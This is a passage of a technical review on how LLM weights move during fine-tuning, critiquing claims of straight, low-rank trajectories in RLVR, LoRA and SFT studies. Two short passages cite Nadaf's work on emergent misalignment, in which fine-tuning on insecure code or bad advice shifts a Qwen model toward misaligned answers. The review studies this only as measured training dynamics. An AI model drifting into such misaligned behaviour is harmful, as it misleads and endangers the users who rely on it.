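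The log-probabilities of words such as "wait" and "but" rose steadily, while those of "earlier" and "alternatively" fell. Tokens whose log-probabilities changed more also tended to have a higher R². Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the largest changes in behaviour are the most organized, but the same pattern appears among random walks with no drift.

Straight lines fit the internal activations, the numbers that pass between layers, even better, with an average R² close to 1 in every layer except the first. That average covers only selected neurons, though, and choosing neurons that change a lot would raise it.

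### The main direction of each weight matrix

*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* tracks a whole weight matrix at a time. The researchers trained three Qwen models with GRPO for 500 steps on MATH, a set of competition problems, and saved the weights after every step.

As the previous section showed, neither the first component's share of the variance nor the line through its coefficient is strong evidence of drift here. The line's R² is 0.98, which steady drift reaches once it has accumulated to about 0.7 times the noise, so the drift could be smaller than the noise.

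The prediction from the first 75 steps is a better test because the study compared the predicted displacement with the real one in both direction (the cosine) and length (predicted divided by real), averaging over matrices. The drift-to-noise ratios in the table are for the totals accumulated by step 500.

| Path | Cosine, step 100 | Cosine, step 500 | Length ratio, step 100 | Length ratio, step 500 |
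|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.72 | 0.35 | 1.26 | 2.70 |
| Driftless walk | 0.78 | 0.35 | 1.17 | 2.47 |
| Drift equal to noise | 0.81 | 0.47 | 1.15 | 1.88 |
| Drift twice the noise | 0.86 | 0.64 | 1.10 | 1.42 |
| Straight, evenly paced run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The measured values are close to those of a driftless walk and far from those of a straight run. A driftless walk would also give a cosine of 0.35 at step 500, because the displacement at that point includes the first 75 steps. The cosine is therefore not evidence of a lasting direction, even though random directions would give almost zero.

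The study also calculated the main direction from all 500 steps and compared it with the displacement at different points. The cosine was 0.50 at step 100, rose to about 0.9, and peaked near step 400. The study attributes the low early value to noisier early updates. A random walk with no drift and constant noise shows the same pattern, with a cosine of 0.62 at step 100, a peak of 0.96 around step 400, and 0.90 at step 500.

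Accuracy on MATH rose from 48.2% to 71.5% during the run, so some of the weights' movement must have been systematic. Judging by these numbers, the systematic part seems to have been small compared with the total movement, so it barely shows in measures that count all movement equally.

### A regression on accuracy

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) describe a different kind of linearity in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*. At each checkpoint, they applied SVD to the displacement of each weight matrix and kept the leading output direction, a unit vector u. They report that u changes almost linearly during training, with an average R² of 0.914.

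This R² measures how closely the model's accuracy on a reasoning benchmark follows a single score computed from the entries of u. It doesn't measure whether u moves in a straight line, or even how u depends on the step number. To compute the score, Cai and colleagues used partial least squares, which weights each entry by how closely it varies with accuracy and then fits a line between the score and accuracy. They calculated R² on the same checkpoints they had used to set these weights.

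With far more entries than checkpoints, such a fit is nearly guaranteed. Let X be the matrix with one row per checkpoint and one column per entry of u, after standardizing each column, and let y be the centred accuracies. The weights are proportional to Xᵀy, so the score at all checkpoints is proportional to

z = XXᵀy.

Now suppose that u is a fresh random vector at every checkpoint and has nothing to do with training. Different rows of X are then nearly at right angles, so XXᵀ is close to d times the identity matrix, where d is the number of entries. The score is therefore close to d·y, a perfect copy of the accuracies. More precisely, with T checkpoints,

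R² ≈ 1/(1 + T/d).

For 40 checkpoints and 4,000 entries, this is 0.99. Random vectors would beat the reported average of 0.914.

If u instead moves slowly, as a random walk does, the score is a smooth curve, which fits the accuracies well when they rise steadily and poorly when they jump about. So a low R² may only mean that the accuracy curve was jagged. This makes the study's controls harder to interpret, in which SFT and distillation (training on a stronger model's answers) showed no such linearity. The controls also covered very different distances, with an average weight change of size 10.75 for SFT and 0.01 for DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

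Cai and colleagues also show two-dimensional plots in which the successive vectors form smooth, nearly straight threads. They made the plots with PCA followed by t-SNE, which places similar vectors near each other. Neighbouring points of a random walk are also similar, so even a walk without drift should produce a smooth thread.

### Predicting the next five checkpoints

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) report the clearest evidence against linearity in *Low-Rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*. In four models of different sizes, they fitted lines to the first 10 checkpoints of RLVR runs and used them to predict only the leading pattern of each matrix's displacement at the next 5. R² was below zero for more than half of the parameter updates, and below −0.5 for some. They conclude that much of the movement isn't linear, and propose a small neural network to predict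 it instead.

R² is mostly above 0.7 in one study and mostly below zero in the other, but the same run can easily produce both because the second study computes R² on held-out data. There, R² compares the squared error with the variation of the five held-out values around their own average, and the line was fitted without those values. A prediction with the right slope but a constant error can therefore score well below zero.

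The worked example in the previous section shows how severe this is. A line explains 89% of the variation in the example's weights over 500 steps. In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 10 steps up to step 150. With that spacing, lines fitted to the first 10 checkpoints of the worked example would predict the next 5 with a pooled R² of about −4.5. With checkpoints 100 steps apart, R² would still be about −0.9. The predictions are poor because noise dominates over short periods and extending a line amplifies it.

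In a random walk without drift, about nine in ten weights would score below zero. If Chen and colleagues found that only a little over half did, their runs were much more predictable than such a walk. Their result therefore rules out a nearly straight, evenly paced path over 150 steps, but it isn't evidence against drift.

Predicting the leading pattern of the displacement, rather than the full displacement, could have lowered their scores further. They found that this pattern accounts for a growing share of the displacement early in training, so it grows faster than the displacement as a whole. A line fitted to the early checkpoints would then fall short later, even if the full displacement were growing at a constant rate. The leading pattern can also rotate between checkpoints, especially early on, when noise makes up most of the displacement.

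The other difference is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weight matrix and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it. If both matrices move linearly, their product contains a t² term, like the layer output in the first section, so the full weight matrix follows a curved path. Chen and colleagues used LoRA for their own method, with a learning rate ten times that of their full-weight runs. They don't specify whether the prediction test used LoRA or full-weight training, so the size of this effect is unknown. Short-term noise is enough to explain the negative scores without either difference.

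### The remaining disagreement

Noise explains Chen and colleagues' result, but it doesn't reconcile the other two studies of RLVR. The median weight in Wang and colleagues' main run suggests that drift was about twice as large as the noise, while the cosines in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* suggest that drift was well below the noise after 500 steps.

Run length may explain part of the gap. Drift accumulates faster than noise, and Wang and colleagues' comparisons extend to 1,200 steps of standard training. A drift-to-noise ratio of 2 at step 1,200 would be about 1.3 at step 500, with a cosine of about 0.52, still well above the measured 0.35.

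The two studies also count weights differently. Wang and colleagues exclude the constant weights and count the rest equally in the median. A cosine includes all weights and is influenced most by those that moved farthest, which may also be the noisiest. In addition, a slowly bending path would have a high R² for each weight, even though its early direction would stop predicting its later course.

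Drift may also weaken during a run. *PRISM* (2026) tracked reinforcement learning in two other models, Granite-3.3 and Nemotron-H, from step 20 to step 960. Most of the distance from the starting weights accumulated in the first 200 to 400 steps, and then the curve flattened. In Nemotron-H's attention layers, the distance at step 400 was 80% of the final distance. At a constant learning rate, a straight, evenly paced run would have covered 42% by then, and a driftless random walk 65%. The run therefore slowed down more than even a driftless walk would, as if later steps partly cancelled earlier ones. If the learning rate fell linearly to zero, those figures would be 66% and 90%, so 80% would still be too high for a straight, evenly paced run but would fit a mixture of drift and noise.

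The cosine between the weight changes in the first and second halves of Wang and colleagues' runs would help explain the high R² values. A value near 0.66 would support steady drift of about twice the noise in the main run, while a value near zero would mean that the high R² values came from a bend. Calculating the cosine requires only three checkpoints and no further training.

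## How many directions fine-tuning uses

A perfectly straight path uses one direction in weight space. Researchers use "low-dimensional" for at least four different properties of fine-tuning, and only one of them describes the path, so a finding that fine-tuning is low-dimensional does not necessarily mean that the path is close to straight. In reinforcement learning, for example, a few directions are often enough to produce most of the improvement in performance, although the weights move in many more.

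### Four kinds of dimension

- Update rank is the number of independent patterns in one weight matrix's total change, ΔW. If the rank is 1, every row of ΔW is a multiple of the same row.
- Trajectory rank is the number of independent directions that a run's displacements span, with each displacement written out as one long vector. A straight path has a trajectory rank of 1.
- Intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of random directions within which training still works.
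- Sparsity is the share of weights that don't change at all.

A 2 × 2 matrix is enough to show that the two ranks are independent. Suppose that at step t the rows of ΔW are (t, 0) and (0, t). The four weights move along a straight line, so the trajectory rank is 1. But neither row is a multiple of the other, so the update rank is 2, the highest possible.

Now suppose that ΔW has these rows at three successive checkpoints:

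- (1, 0) and (0, 0)
- (1, 1) and (1, 1)
- (0, 0) and (0, 1)

Each change has rank 1, but none is a linear combination of the other two, so the trajectory rank is 3. The first and last displacements are at right angles.

An update's sparsity doesn't determine its rank. Adding 1 to each diagonal entry of a 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix changes only 0.1% of the weights but is a full-rank update, while adding 1 to every entry is a rank-1 update.

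Two studies from the previous section use "rank-1" differently. Cai and colleagues use it for update rank, and *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* uses it for trajectory rank. The single direction that the second study finds for each weight matrix could itself be a full-rank matrix.

Intrinsic dimension has the longest history. Li and colleagues (2018) trained networks with weights θ = θ(0) + Pz, where P is a fixed random matrix with d columns and z is a list of d trainable numbers. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko recount that for many tasks, d could be far smaller than the number of weights. Aghajanyan, Gupta and Zettlemoyer (2021) argued that a low intrinsic dimension explains why fine-tuning works so well on pretrained language models.

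A low intrinsic dimension means that good models are plentiful. In three dimensions, for example, if the good models fill a plane, almost any line through the starting point will cross it, so searching along one random direction is enough. If they fill only a line, the search needs a random plane through that point. In either case, an unrestricted run could still reach a good model by a winding path.

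### How LoRA works

LoRA limits the update rank by adding the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to the frozen weight matrix W:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA,

where r is the chosen rank and α is a constant. If W is 4,096 × 4,096, it has 16.8 million weights. B is then 4,096 × r and A is r × 4,096, so at rank 1 they have only 8,192 weights between them.

A starts with random values and B with zeros, so their product is zero and the model is unchanged at first. The gradient for A contains B as a factor, so it is zero too, and the first step changes only B. The rows of the first change in W are therefore combinations of the r random rows of A, much as in the random-subspace test. After that, A also changes and its rows can rotate, so even a rank-1 adapter can follow a path with corners like those in the second example above.

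Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* compared LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning, using the best learning rate for each. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, rank 1 matched full fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B. In supervised fine-tuning on two large datasets, low-rank adapters kept up with full fine-tuning at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks.

The proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning provides less information than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). If each answer yields one bit (pass or fail), 10,000 problems with 32 answers each yield 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for this model has 3 million weights. In SFT, every token provides information. This explains why a small adapter has enough capacity for reinforcement learning, but it doesn't predict which directions an unrestricted run would take.

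Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further with a method called TinyLoRA. It takes the SVD of each pretrained matrix, keeps the largest components as U, Σ and V, and trains only the numbers v₁, …, v_u in

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ,

where the P matrices are small, random and fixed. All the matrices in the model can share the same trained numbers. With 13 of them, the whole run stays in a 13-dimensional flat region of weight space, so its trajectory rank can't exceed 13.

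On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 76% to 91% with reinforcement learning and to 83% with SFT. With 120 trained parameters, it reached 95% with reinforcement learning and 84% with SFT. The starting score is uncertain, because the same starting model scores 88.2% in a second training setup. Part of the rise from 76% may therefore come from learning the expected answer format.

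Harder benchmarks are a better test of how few directions are enough. Averaged over six benchmarks, training 196 parameters gave 87% of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training 13 gave 66%. But starting from another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Math, training 196 parameters gave only 29%. So the number of directions needed depends heavily on what the model can already do.

The number of directions also depends on the task. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that rank 1 was enough for safety fine-tuning of a 14-billion-weight model. One possible reason is that a single direction in a model's activations often controls whether it refuses a request.

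### Keeping only the largest component

LoRA restricts the update before training. Cai and colleagues trained all the weights and then discarded most of the result. They split each matrix's change into its singular components,

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

kept only the first, and enlarged it until it was as long as the whole of ΔW. Adding this to the starting model gave, on average, 99.17% of the accuracy of models trained with reinforcement learning.

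This figure is a ratio of two accuracies, not a share of the improvement. If training raised accuracy from 60% to 80%, a model that had learned nothing would still score 75%. A run on a simple poker game is a cleaner test because the model's win rate started near zero. It won 3% of games after the first twentieth of training and 65% at the end, and keeping only the first component gave 62%, so the use of a ratio doesn't alone explain the result.

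SFT and distillation gave very different results on MATH-500's competition problems. In the table, length is the size of ΔW as a vector, and accuracy is relative to the fully trained model's.

| Training method | Average length of ΔW | First component's share of length | Accuracy with first component | Accuracy with top 90% of components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation, fixed answers | 21.24 | 12.6% | 1.5% | 23.25% |
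| SFT | 10.75 | 7.7% | 2.5% | 46.75% |
| Distillation, model's own answers | 1.46 | 10.45% | 56.4% | 89.25% |
| DPO (training on preferred and rejected answers) | 0.79 | 11.42% | 62.25% | 93.25% |
| DAPO (reinforcement learning) | 0.01 | 19.3% | 100% | 100% |

Cai and colleagues attribute the pattern to training on the model's own answers and to limits on how far its behaviour can shift. But accuracy with the first component falls steadily as the change gets longer, so length alone could explain the order.

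The rescaling moves the SFT model much farther than the DAPO model. The first SFT component has 7.7% of the length, so the test multiplies it by 13 and moves the model 10.75 units in a single pattern, compared with a multiplier of about 5 and a move of 0.01 units in DAPO. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B-Base, the starting model for the SFT run, solved 73.9% of MATH problems in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*. With the rescaled SFT component, it solved at most 2.5%. The enlarged component evidently broke the model, so this result doesn't show how much the component contributes at its normal size.

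However, rescaling can't explain the last column. The smallest tenth of the components must hold less than a tenth of the squared length, so removing them hardly changes the scale, yet the SFT model lost more than half its accuracy. This suggests that SFT depends on many small components, but a loss this large from such a small change needs replication.

For reinforcement learning, the test shows that the components responsible for performance account for only a small part of the weight change. The first component has 19.3% of the change's length, or less than 4% of its squared length. This is well above chance, since the first component of a random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 3% of the length. Most of the movement is in the other components and seems unnecessary for these benchmarks.

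Cai and colleagues found that several components besides the first also improved reasoning when added individually. When they varied the first component's length, accuracy peaked at about 0.7 of the full length of ΔW, which is 3.6 times the component's normal length if that is 19.3% of the full length. The enlarged component may therefore be substituting for others with similar effects.

*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* also kept one direction per matrix and preserved nearly all the accuracy gain, but its test is much easier to pass. It kept the run's main direction, which would preserve 81% of the squared final displacement even in a random walk with no drift. Cai and colleagues' first component preserves less than 4% of the squared final displacement, so its success is much stronger evidence of which changes matter.

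Chen and colleagues found that the first component has a larger share of the sum of the singular values with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. Some of this difference follows from LoRA's limited rank. A rank-16 adapter has at most 16 nonzero singular values, so the largest must be at least a sixteenth of their sum, whereas a full matrix can divide the sum among thousands.

### Sparse updates and rounding

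*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after training. Reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% for supervised fine-tuning. Yet the changes from reinforcement learning had almost full rank, averaging over 99% of the maximum in each of the four models checked.

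This doesn't contradict Cai and colleagues' result. Rank counts every nonzero component, however small, so an update can have full rank even if one component accounts for nearly all of the performance gain.

Much of the sparsity comes from rounding, because most of these models store weights in BF16, a 16-bit format. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), BF16 rounds away changes to a weight w that are smaller than roughly |w|/256. At the learning rates typical of reinforcement learning, most single updates fall below this threshold.

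Training software often keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights alongside the less precise BF16 copy, so that small changes can accumulate. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) compared the two copies of a 30-billion-weight model in five reinforcement learning settings, measuring changes between two synchronizations rather than over a whole run. The 32-bit updates were not sparse, and the sparsity appeared only when they were converted to BF16. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that, over longer training, a higher learning rate removed most of the sparsity. It also cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which the sparsity mostly vanished with 32-bit storage.

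Rounding is more likely to preserve changes to the remaining weights if they drift in one direction. Where 60 steps in the same direction are enough to change a saved weight, a random walk typically needs about 3,600. Rounding can also raise the rank of the update. A small rank-1 change survives only where it is large relative to the existing weight, so a regular pattern becomes scattered jumps, usually with full rank. The full-rank result is therefore weak evidence that the underlying update had many important directions.

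Mukherjee and colleagues also ignored differences below 10⁻⁵. For weights smaller than about 0.002, neighbouring BF16 values are closer together than that, so this rule misses real changes. Zhu and colleagues used a tolerance scaled to each weight's size and found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning, against 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. The gap is still large, but SFT can also leave most weights unchanged. When Mukherjee and colleagues used SFT to train a model on correct answers it had generated itself, 91.2% of the weights stayed the same. They argue that familiar training data requires smaller changes. Differences in learning rate may also contribute to the gap, but the published models' training settings weren't always available to check this.

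In another experiment, they retrained two models, updating only the weights that had changed in the first run and freezing the rest. The new models performed as well as the originals or better, and 94% of the weights in one and 90.5% in the other matched the originals. Most of those matches were guaranteed, because neither run changed the frozen weights. If about 80% of the weights were frozen, only roughly half to two thirds of the others matched.

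### Updates away from the principal directions

Zhu and colleagues also examined where the changes fall within each pretrained matrix. They used SVD to rebuild the matrix from its largest components and called the largest entries of the rebuilt matrix the principal weights. Reinforcement learning changed these weights less often than expected by chance. It also rotated the matrix's leading singular directions much less than SFT did. They conclude that reinforcement learning avoids the principal directions while SFT targets them.

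Both measurements have simpler explanations. Principal weights tend to be large, and rounding hides more changes in large weights. The rotation of a matrix's leading directions is at most proportional to the size of the update, so a small update rotates them little, whatever its direction.

When Zhu and colleagues trained only the principal half of the weights, the model moved away from its starting behaviour slowly and learned poorly. Training only the small and non-principal weights, about 70% of the total, closely tracked full training. PiSSA, a LoRA variant that starts from the principal directions, did no better than ordinary LoRA and often collapsed at high learning rates.

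Reinforcement learning therefore seems able to work without updating the principal weights. But it can also work entirely within the principal directions, because TinyLoRA builds every change from the largest singular components and still improves reasoning. Unrestricted training tends to make off-principal changes, but other changes can also produce good models.

### Whether the useful directions stay fixed

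A path is straight only if its direction stays the same. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko tested whether one fixed set of directions could restore a forgotten skill. They trained a transformer with about 500,000 weights on four digit-sequence tasks, then on one task until it forgot another, and then briefly on all four again. At the point of forgetting, they calculated gradients from many batches of the forgotten task and called the main directions of those gradients the "task plane".

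Unrestricted training for up to 100 steps brought exact-match accuracy to 0.30. Training restricted to the task plane reached only 0.10, or 0.07 when the plane was calculated before the forgetting. The plane's overlap with its original position fell from 1.0 to between 0.12 and 0.17 within 100 steps, still far above the 0.00006 expected for random planes. The starting value is 1.0 because the plane is compared with itself, so some of the fall may come from noise in estimating the plane from a limited number of batches.

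A repeat of the experiment used LoRA adapters on DistilGPT-2 and GPT-2, in six runs with 50 recovery steps each. The task plane at the point of forgetting contained only about 15% of the recovery displacement. The subspace spanned by the first 10 recovery steps contained about 77% of the displacement, and the subspace spanned by the first 20 contained about 90%.

In a driftless random walk, the first 10 of 50 steps would account for 20% of the squared displacement if all steps were the same size, and 49% if the learning rate fell linearly to zero. The observed 77% is therefore good evidence that later steps reused earlier directions. It is also evidence against a straight path, on which the first step alone would give the direction of the whole displacement.

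Random search gave further evidence that the early steps contain useful directions. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko tried random changes of a fixed size within each candidate set of directions and kept the best. If a is the direction that improves the task fastest and P_U a is the part of it inside a set of r directions, the typical gain is proportional to ‖P_U a‖/√r, so adding directions that don't help lowers it. The best changes raised accuracy by 0.165 on average within the directions from the first 10 steps, but by only 0.023 within the task plane.

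One of their results suggests the opposite. When they restricted gradient descent on the adapters to the task plane, accuracy rose by 0.052, almost as much as the 0.060 from unrestricted training. Restricting it to the directions of the first 10 steps raised accuracy by only 0.012. They draw no geometric conclusion from this, arguing that the restriction itself changes the path. But it shows that training within a plane containing 15% of the displacement can achieve 87% of the gain. As in Cai and colleagues' test, the directions that account for most of the movement aren't necessarily the ones needed to improve performance.

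The evidence from larger models is less clear. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko estimated how many directions the gradients used in Qwen models, then repeated the calculation with random noise of the same length in place of each gradient. In some layers of the 3-billion-weight model, the real gradients used clearly fewer directions than the noise. In the 7-billion-weight model, the two estimates were almost the same, so the low estimate for the real gradients could have come from using only a few dozen batches. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko measured the plane's drift only in the small synthetic model, and the LoRA results come from two pairs of tasks.

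## Why a path stays straight or bends

Fine-tuning follows a straight path as long as its average gradient keeps the same direction. The direction usually changes, because training corrects some errors sooner than others. Wang and colleagues argue that noisy rewards keep RLVR's path straight, but their theorem contains no noise, and adding noise to SFT closed only about a third of the gap in straightness between SFT and RLVR. Two simpler causes fit their results better, though their runs don't isolate either one. RLVR moves the weights a very short distance, and its reward signal fades slowly.

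### How curvature bends a path

The simplest loss on which a path can bend is a quadratic one, shaped like a bowl. Its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, defines a set of perpendicular directions, each with its own curvature λ. Along each direction, the gradient is λ times the remaining distance to the minimum. If that distance is d at the start, gradient descent with small steps produces a displacement of

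d(1 − e^(−λt)),

where t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

If a steep direction has λ = 1 and d = 1, and a shallow direction has λ = 0.01 and d = 10, each accounts for half of the starting loss. But the gradient is ten times larger along the steep direction, so training starts in a direction only 5.7° away from it.

| t | Displacement, steep direction | Displacement, shallow direction | Angle from steep direction | Loss remaining |
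|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 8.9° | 56% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 43.6° | 41% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 6.32 | 81.0° | 7% |
| No limit | 1 | 10 | 84.3° | 0% |

Most of the turn happens at a single corner. By t = 5 the run has covered 99% of the distance along the steep direction, and from then on it moves almost straight along the shallow one, so checkpoints saved only after that point would lie close to a line. Over the whole run up to t = 100, a line fits the movement along the shallow direction with an R² of 0.98 and the movement along the steep direction with an R² of 0.06, even though the run contains no noise.

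The path is exactly straight only if Hg is a multiple of g, where g is the first gradient and H is the Hessian. This follows from the displacement after two steps, which is −η(2g − ηHg) for learning rate η. Each further step adds a term with one more factor of H. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko use this to show that the displacement lies in the space spanned by g, Hg, H²g and so on, and in general not along one fixed direction.

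The path is straight when all the curvatures are equal, or when the gradient lies along a single Hessian direction. With equal curvatures, the run still slows down exponentially along that straight path. Any path is also nearly straight while it is short, whatever the curvatures. At t = 0.1/λ, where λ is the curvature in the steepest direction, progress in that direction is only 5% behind a constant pace. This limit is strict, because gradient descent is stable at learning rates up to 2/λ, and a single step at half that rate already takes the run to t = 1/λ.

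Equal curvatures seem unlikely in practice. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studied three versions of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sporting advice. Nadaf took eight main directions from their weight changes and measured how sharply a behavioural loss curved along each. The curvatures added up to 6.9 times the total for eight random directions, and they varied by more than a factor of ten. On a quadratic loss with that spread, a run that moved in all eight directions would turn once it had converged along the most sharply curved one.

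Fine-tuning paths deviate from a straight line, but it is hard to tell how much of the deviation is bending rather than noise. In the RLVR runs of *RISE* (2026), the first principal component held 68.2% of the variance and the first three held about 87%. *RISE* attributes the shortfall from 100% to curvature along the path. A driftless random walk would give 61% and 83% with centring, or 81% and 93% without, so noise could account for most of the shortfall. *RISE* also found almost the same leading share in two models whose sizes differed by a factor of five and took this as a sign of a common training dynamic, but random walks would show the same agreement.

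### How Adam changes the bend

Early in training and at a small learning rate, Adam behaves much like sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of its gradient to choose the direction. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) found in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* that the two perform comparably in fine-tuning.

Suppose the steep and shallow directions in the example each correspond to a single weight. Sign descent starts at 45° instead of 5.7°, reaches (1, 1), and then changes only the shallow weight until it reaches (1, 10). The path still has a corner, but the turn is smaller and the speed is constant along each leg.

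This improvement disappears if the steep direction runs diagonally between the two weights. Both gradients then start with the same sign, so sign descent moves exactly along the steep direction. When a tenth of the distance in that direction remains, one sign flips and the path turns through a right angle. Adam rescales each weight's update separately, so it can't even out differences in curvature between directions that combine weights.

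Adam behaves differently again in RLVR, where the gradient size it divides each step by is mostly noise. The average step is then roughly η·g/s, where g is the weight's true gradient and s is the size of its noise. This is ordinary gradient descent with a separate learning rate, η/s, for each weight, so the steps shrink as g shrinks, as in the bowl. If the steeper weights are also noisier, dividing by s brings the effective curvatures of different weights closer together and straightens the path.

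### The lazy regime

A neural network's loss is not quadratic, but a Taylor expansion shows when it is close to quadratic. For a displacement δ, a network output f is

f(θ₀ + δ) = f(θ₀) + ∇f·δ + ½ δᵀ(∇²f)δ + …

The first-order term is proportional to δ, and the second-order term is proportional to δ². In the product network from the first section, which starts with both weights at 1, raising each weight by 1 gives a first-order change of 2 and a remainder of 1. Raising each by 0.1 gives a first-order change of 0.2 and a remainder of 0.01. The lazy regime is the range of displacements within which the remainder is too small to matter.

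In the lazy regime, the outputs change in proportion to changes in the weights, but the path can still bend. The loss gradient is Jᵀr, where J is the matrix of the outputs' gradients and r is the list of errors in the outputs. J stays fixed in this regime, but r changes as the model learns. A squared-error loss is then exactly quadratic in the weights, with Hessian JᵀJ, so the path of a perfectly lazy run can bend in the same way as in the example above. For the path to be straight, the errors must also stay in the same proportions to one another.

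Malladi and colleagues gave an early account of language-model fine-tuning in these terms, using the neural tangent kernel, a table of the dot products ∇f(x)·∇f(x′) for pairs of inputs. Each entry measures how much a gradient step on x′ changes the output for x. If J stays fixed, so does the kernel, which then determines the whole course of training. They proved that the kernel stays fixed in very wide networks when a suitable prompt already lets the pretrained model nearly solve the task, because the weights then need to change only a little.

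"A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning" tested for kernel behaviour in RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million weights, using 14 classification tasks and 16 or 64 examples per label. Eight tasks consistently showed it. Tasks with awkward prompts did not, including a question-sorting task whose prompt was just a colon. On a news-sorting task the kernel itself worked well, but fine-tuning didn't behave like it, apparently because the best learning rate was too large.

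The thresholds were generous. A task passed if the first-order model recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning and the average relative change in the kernel was below 2. A kernel in which every entry doubled would therefore count as fixed. The result supports a rough approximation on easy classification tasks, a very different setting from 1,200 steps of RLVR on competition mathematics.

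Pingjie Wang, Hongcheng Liu and colleagues later tested much larger models in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025). They tracked the kernels of Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B during LoRA training on financial sentiment. The kernels changed in size but hardly in direction, with cosines above 0.99 to their starting values. Wang and colleagues also proved that a change in size alone affects how fast training moves along its path but not the path itself.

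A cosine of 0.99 between kernels is weaker evidence than it seems, because the paper's bound still allows a disturbance of 14% of the kernel's size. The cosine can also easily be high if all the gradients share a large common part.

Fine-tuning is not automatically lazy. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) trained RoBERTa with LoRA and added a penalty on the squared distance from the starting weights. They compared its outputs with those of a separate linearized model, which replaces the network with its first-order expansion. On a sentiment task, the strongest penalty cut the displacement from 2.52 to 0.29 and the gap in outputs from 2.79 to 1.71, while accuracy fell from 91.6% to 89.3%. The weakest penalty cut the displacement to 1.59 but widened the gap to 3.40.

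If the gap came only from the second-order term, the strongest penalty should have removed about 99% of it instead of 39%. The linearized model has its own weights, so part of the gap probably comes from the two training runs diverging. The trend supports the theory, but the numbers don't isolate the Taylor remainder.

For RLVR, the evidence is the small t² term that Wang and colleagues found in one layer, described in the first section. Most of the change in that layer's output came from W₀·Δx, the effect of earlier layers changing its input, and changes to the layer's own weights contributed little. The check supports a proportional response in that layer, but it assumes that x changes steadily, and x depends on every earlier layer.

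A July 2026 experiment by Nadaf might suggest that first-order predictions hold over hundreds of steps. Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on insecure code and used only the first gradient to calculate how a sign step would shift the log-probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones. The predicted shifts correlated with the actual shifts at 0.77 to 0.80 across 75 groups of prompts. The actual shift per unit of predicted shift was nearly the same at step 20 (1.57×10⁻⁶) and step 375 (1.60×10⁻⁶).

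The prediction worked about equally well at steps 20 and 375, and the slope stayed constant. This means that this part of the effect had formed by step 20 and then stopped growing. That is evidence against an even pace, which would have made the effect almost 19 times as large at step 375 as at step 20. Most of the correlation reflects how easily each group of prompts shifts under any training. Predictions for the insecure code and for the same code presented as teaching material correlated at 0.99.

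### The argument from noisy rewards

Wang and colleagues first rule out three possible causes of RLVR's high R² values. They reject small updates as the cause because weights that changed by more than 5% still had an average R² above 0.7. A tenfold higher learning rate also still gave a median of 0.835, even though accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 42% to 32%. They reject AdamW because plain SGD gave a median of 0.810, though they describe that run as using learning rates of 0.1 to 1 while their results table lists 10⁻⁶. They reject earlier SFT because a run that started directly from the Qwen3-8B base model had the highest median, 0.868.

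Wang and colleagues start their own explanation with the noise that GRPO creates by giving every token in an answer the same score. Over many steps this noise cancels, leaving the patterns that successful answers share most often. They compare this to a low-pass filter, because noise drowns out rare, fine-grained patterns while the frequent ones supply a steady direction.

Their theorem makes part of this precise. Let v be the average gradient of log-probability over the starting model's correct answers. Let p be the current pass rate and σ = √(p(1 − p)) the standard deviation of the reward. The theorem assumes a lazy regime in which the gradient of any answer's log-probability changes by at most κ‖δ‖ after a displacement δ. The GRPO gradient g then satisfies

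‖g − (p/σ)v‖ ≤ (1/σ)(‖K‖ + 2κ)‖δ‖ + (2CL/σ)‖δ‖².

Here K is the covariance matrix of the correct answers' gradients at the start, ‖K‖ is its largest eigenvalue, L is the length of the longest gradient, and C depends on the curvature of the log-probabilities.

The proof compares the gradient at θ₀ + δ with the gradient at θ₀. At θ₀, the average gradient over all answers is zero because their probabilities always add up to 1, so only the correct answers' share is left and g points exactly along v. Moving the weights by δ changes each answer's gradient, which gives the κ term. It also makes some correct answers more probable than others, which shifts the average towards their gradients and gives the K term.

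### Whether noise is the cause

The theorem doesn't involve reward noise, because the gradient g is already an average over all prompts and answers, which cancels the noise. The reward's standard deviation σ divides both the fixed direction and the bound, so it doesn't affect their ratio. The closest thing to noise is K, the spread among correct answers' gradients, and a larger K loosens the bound.

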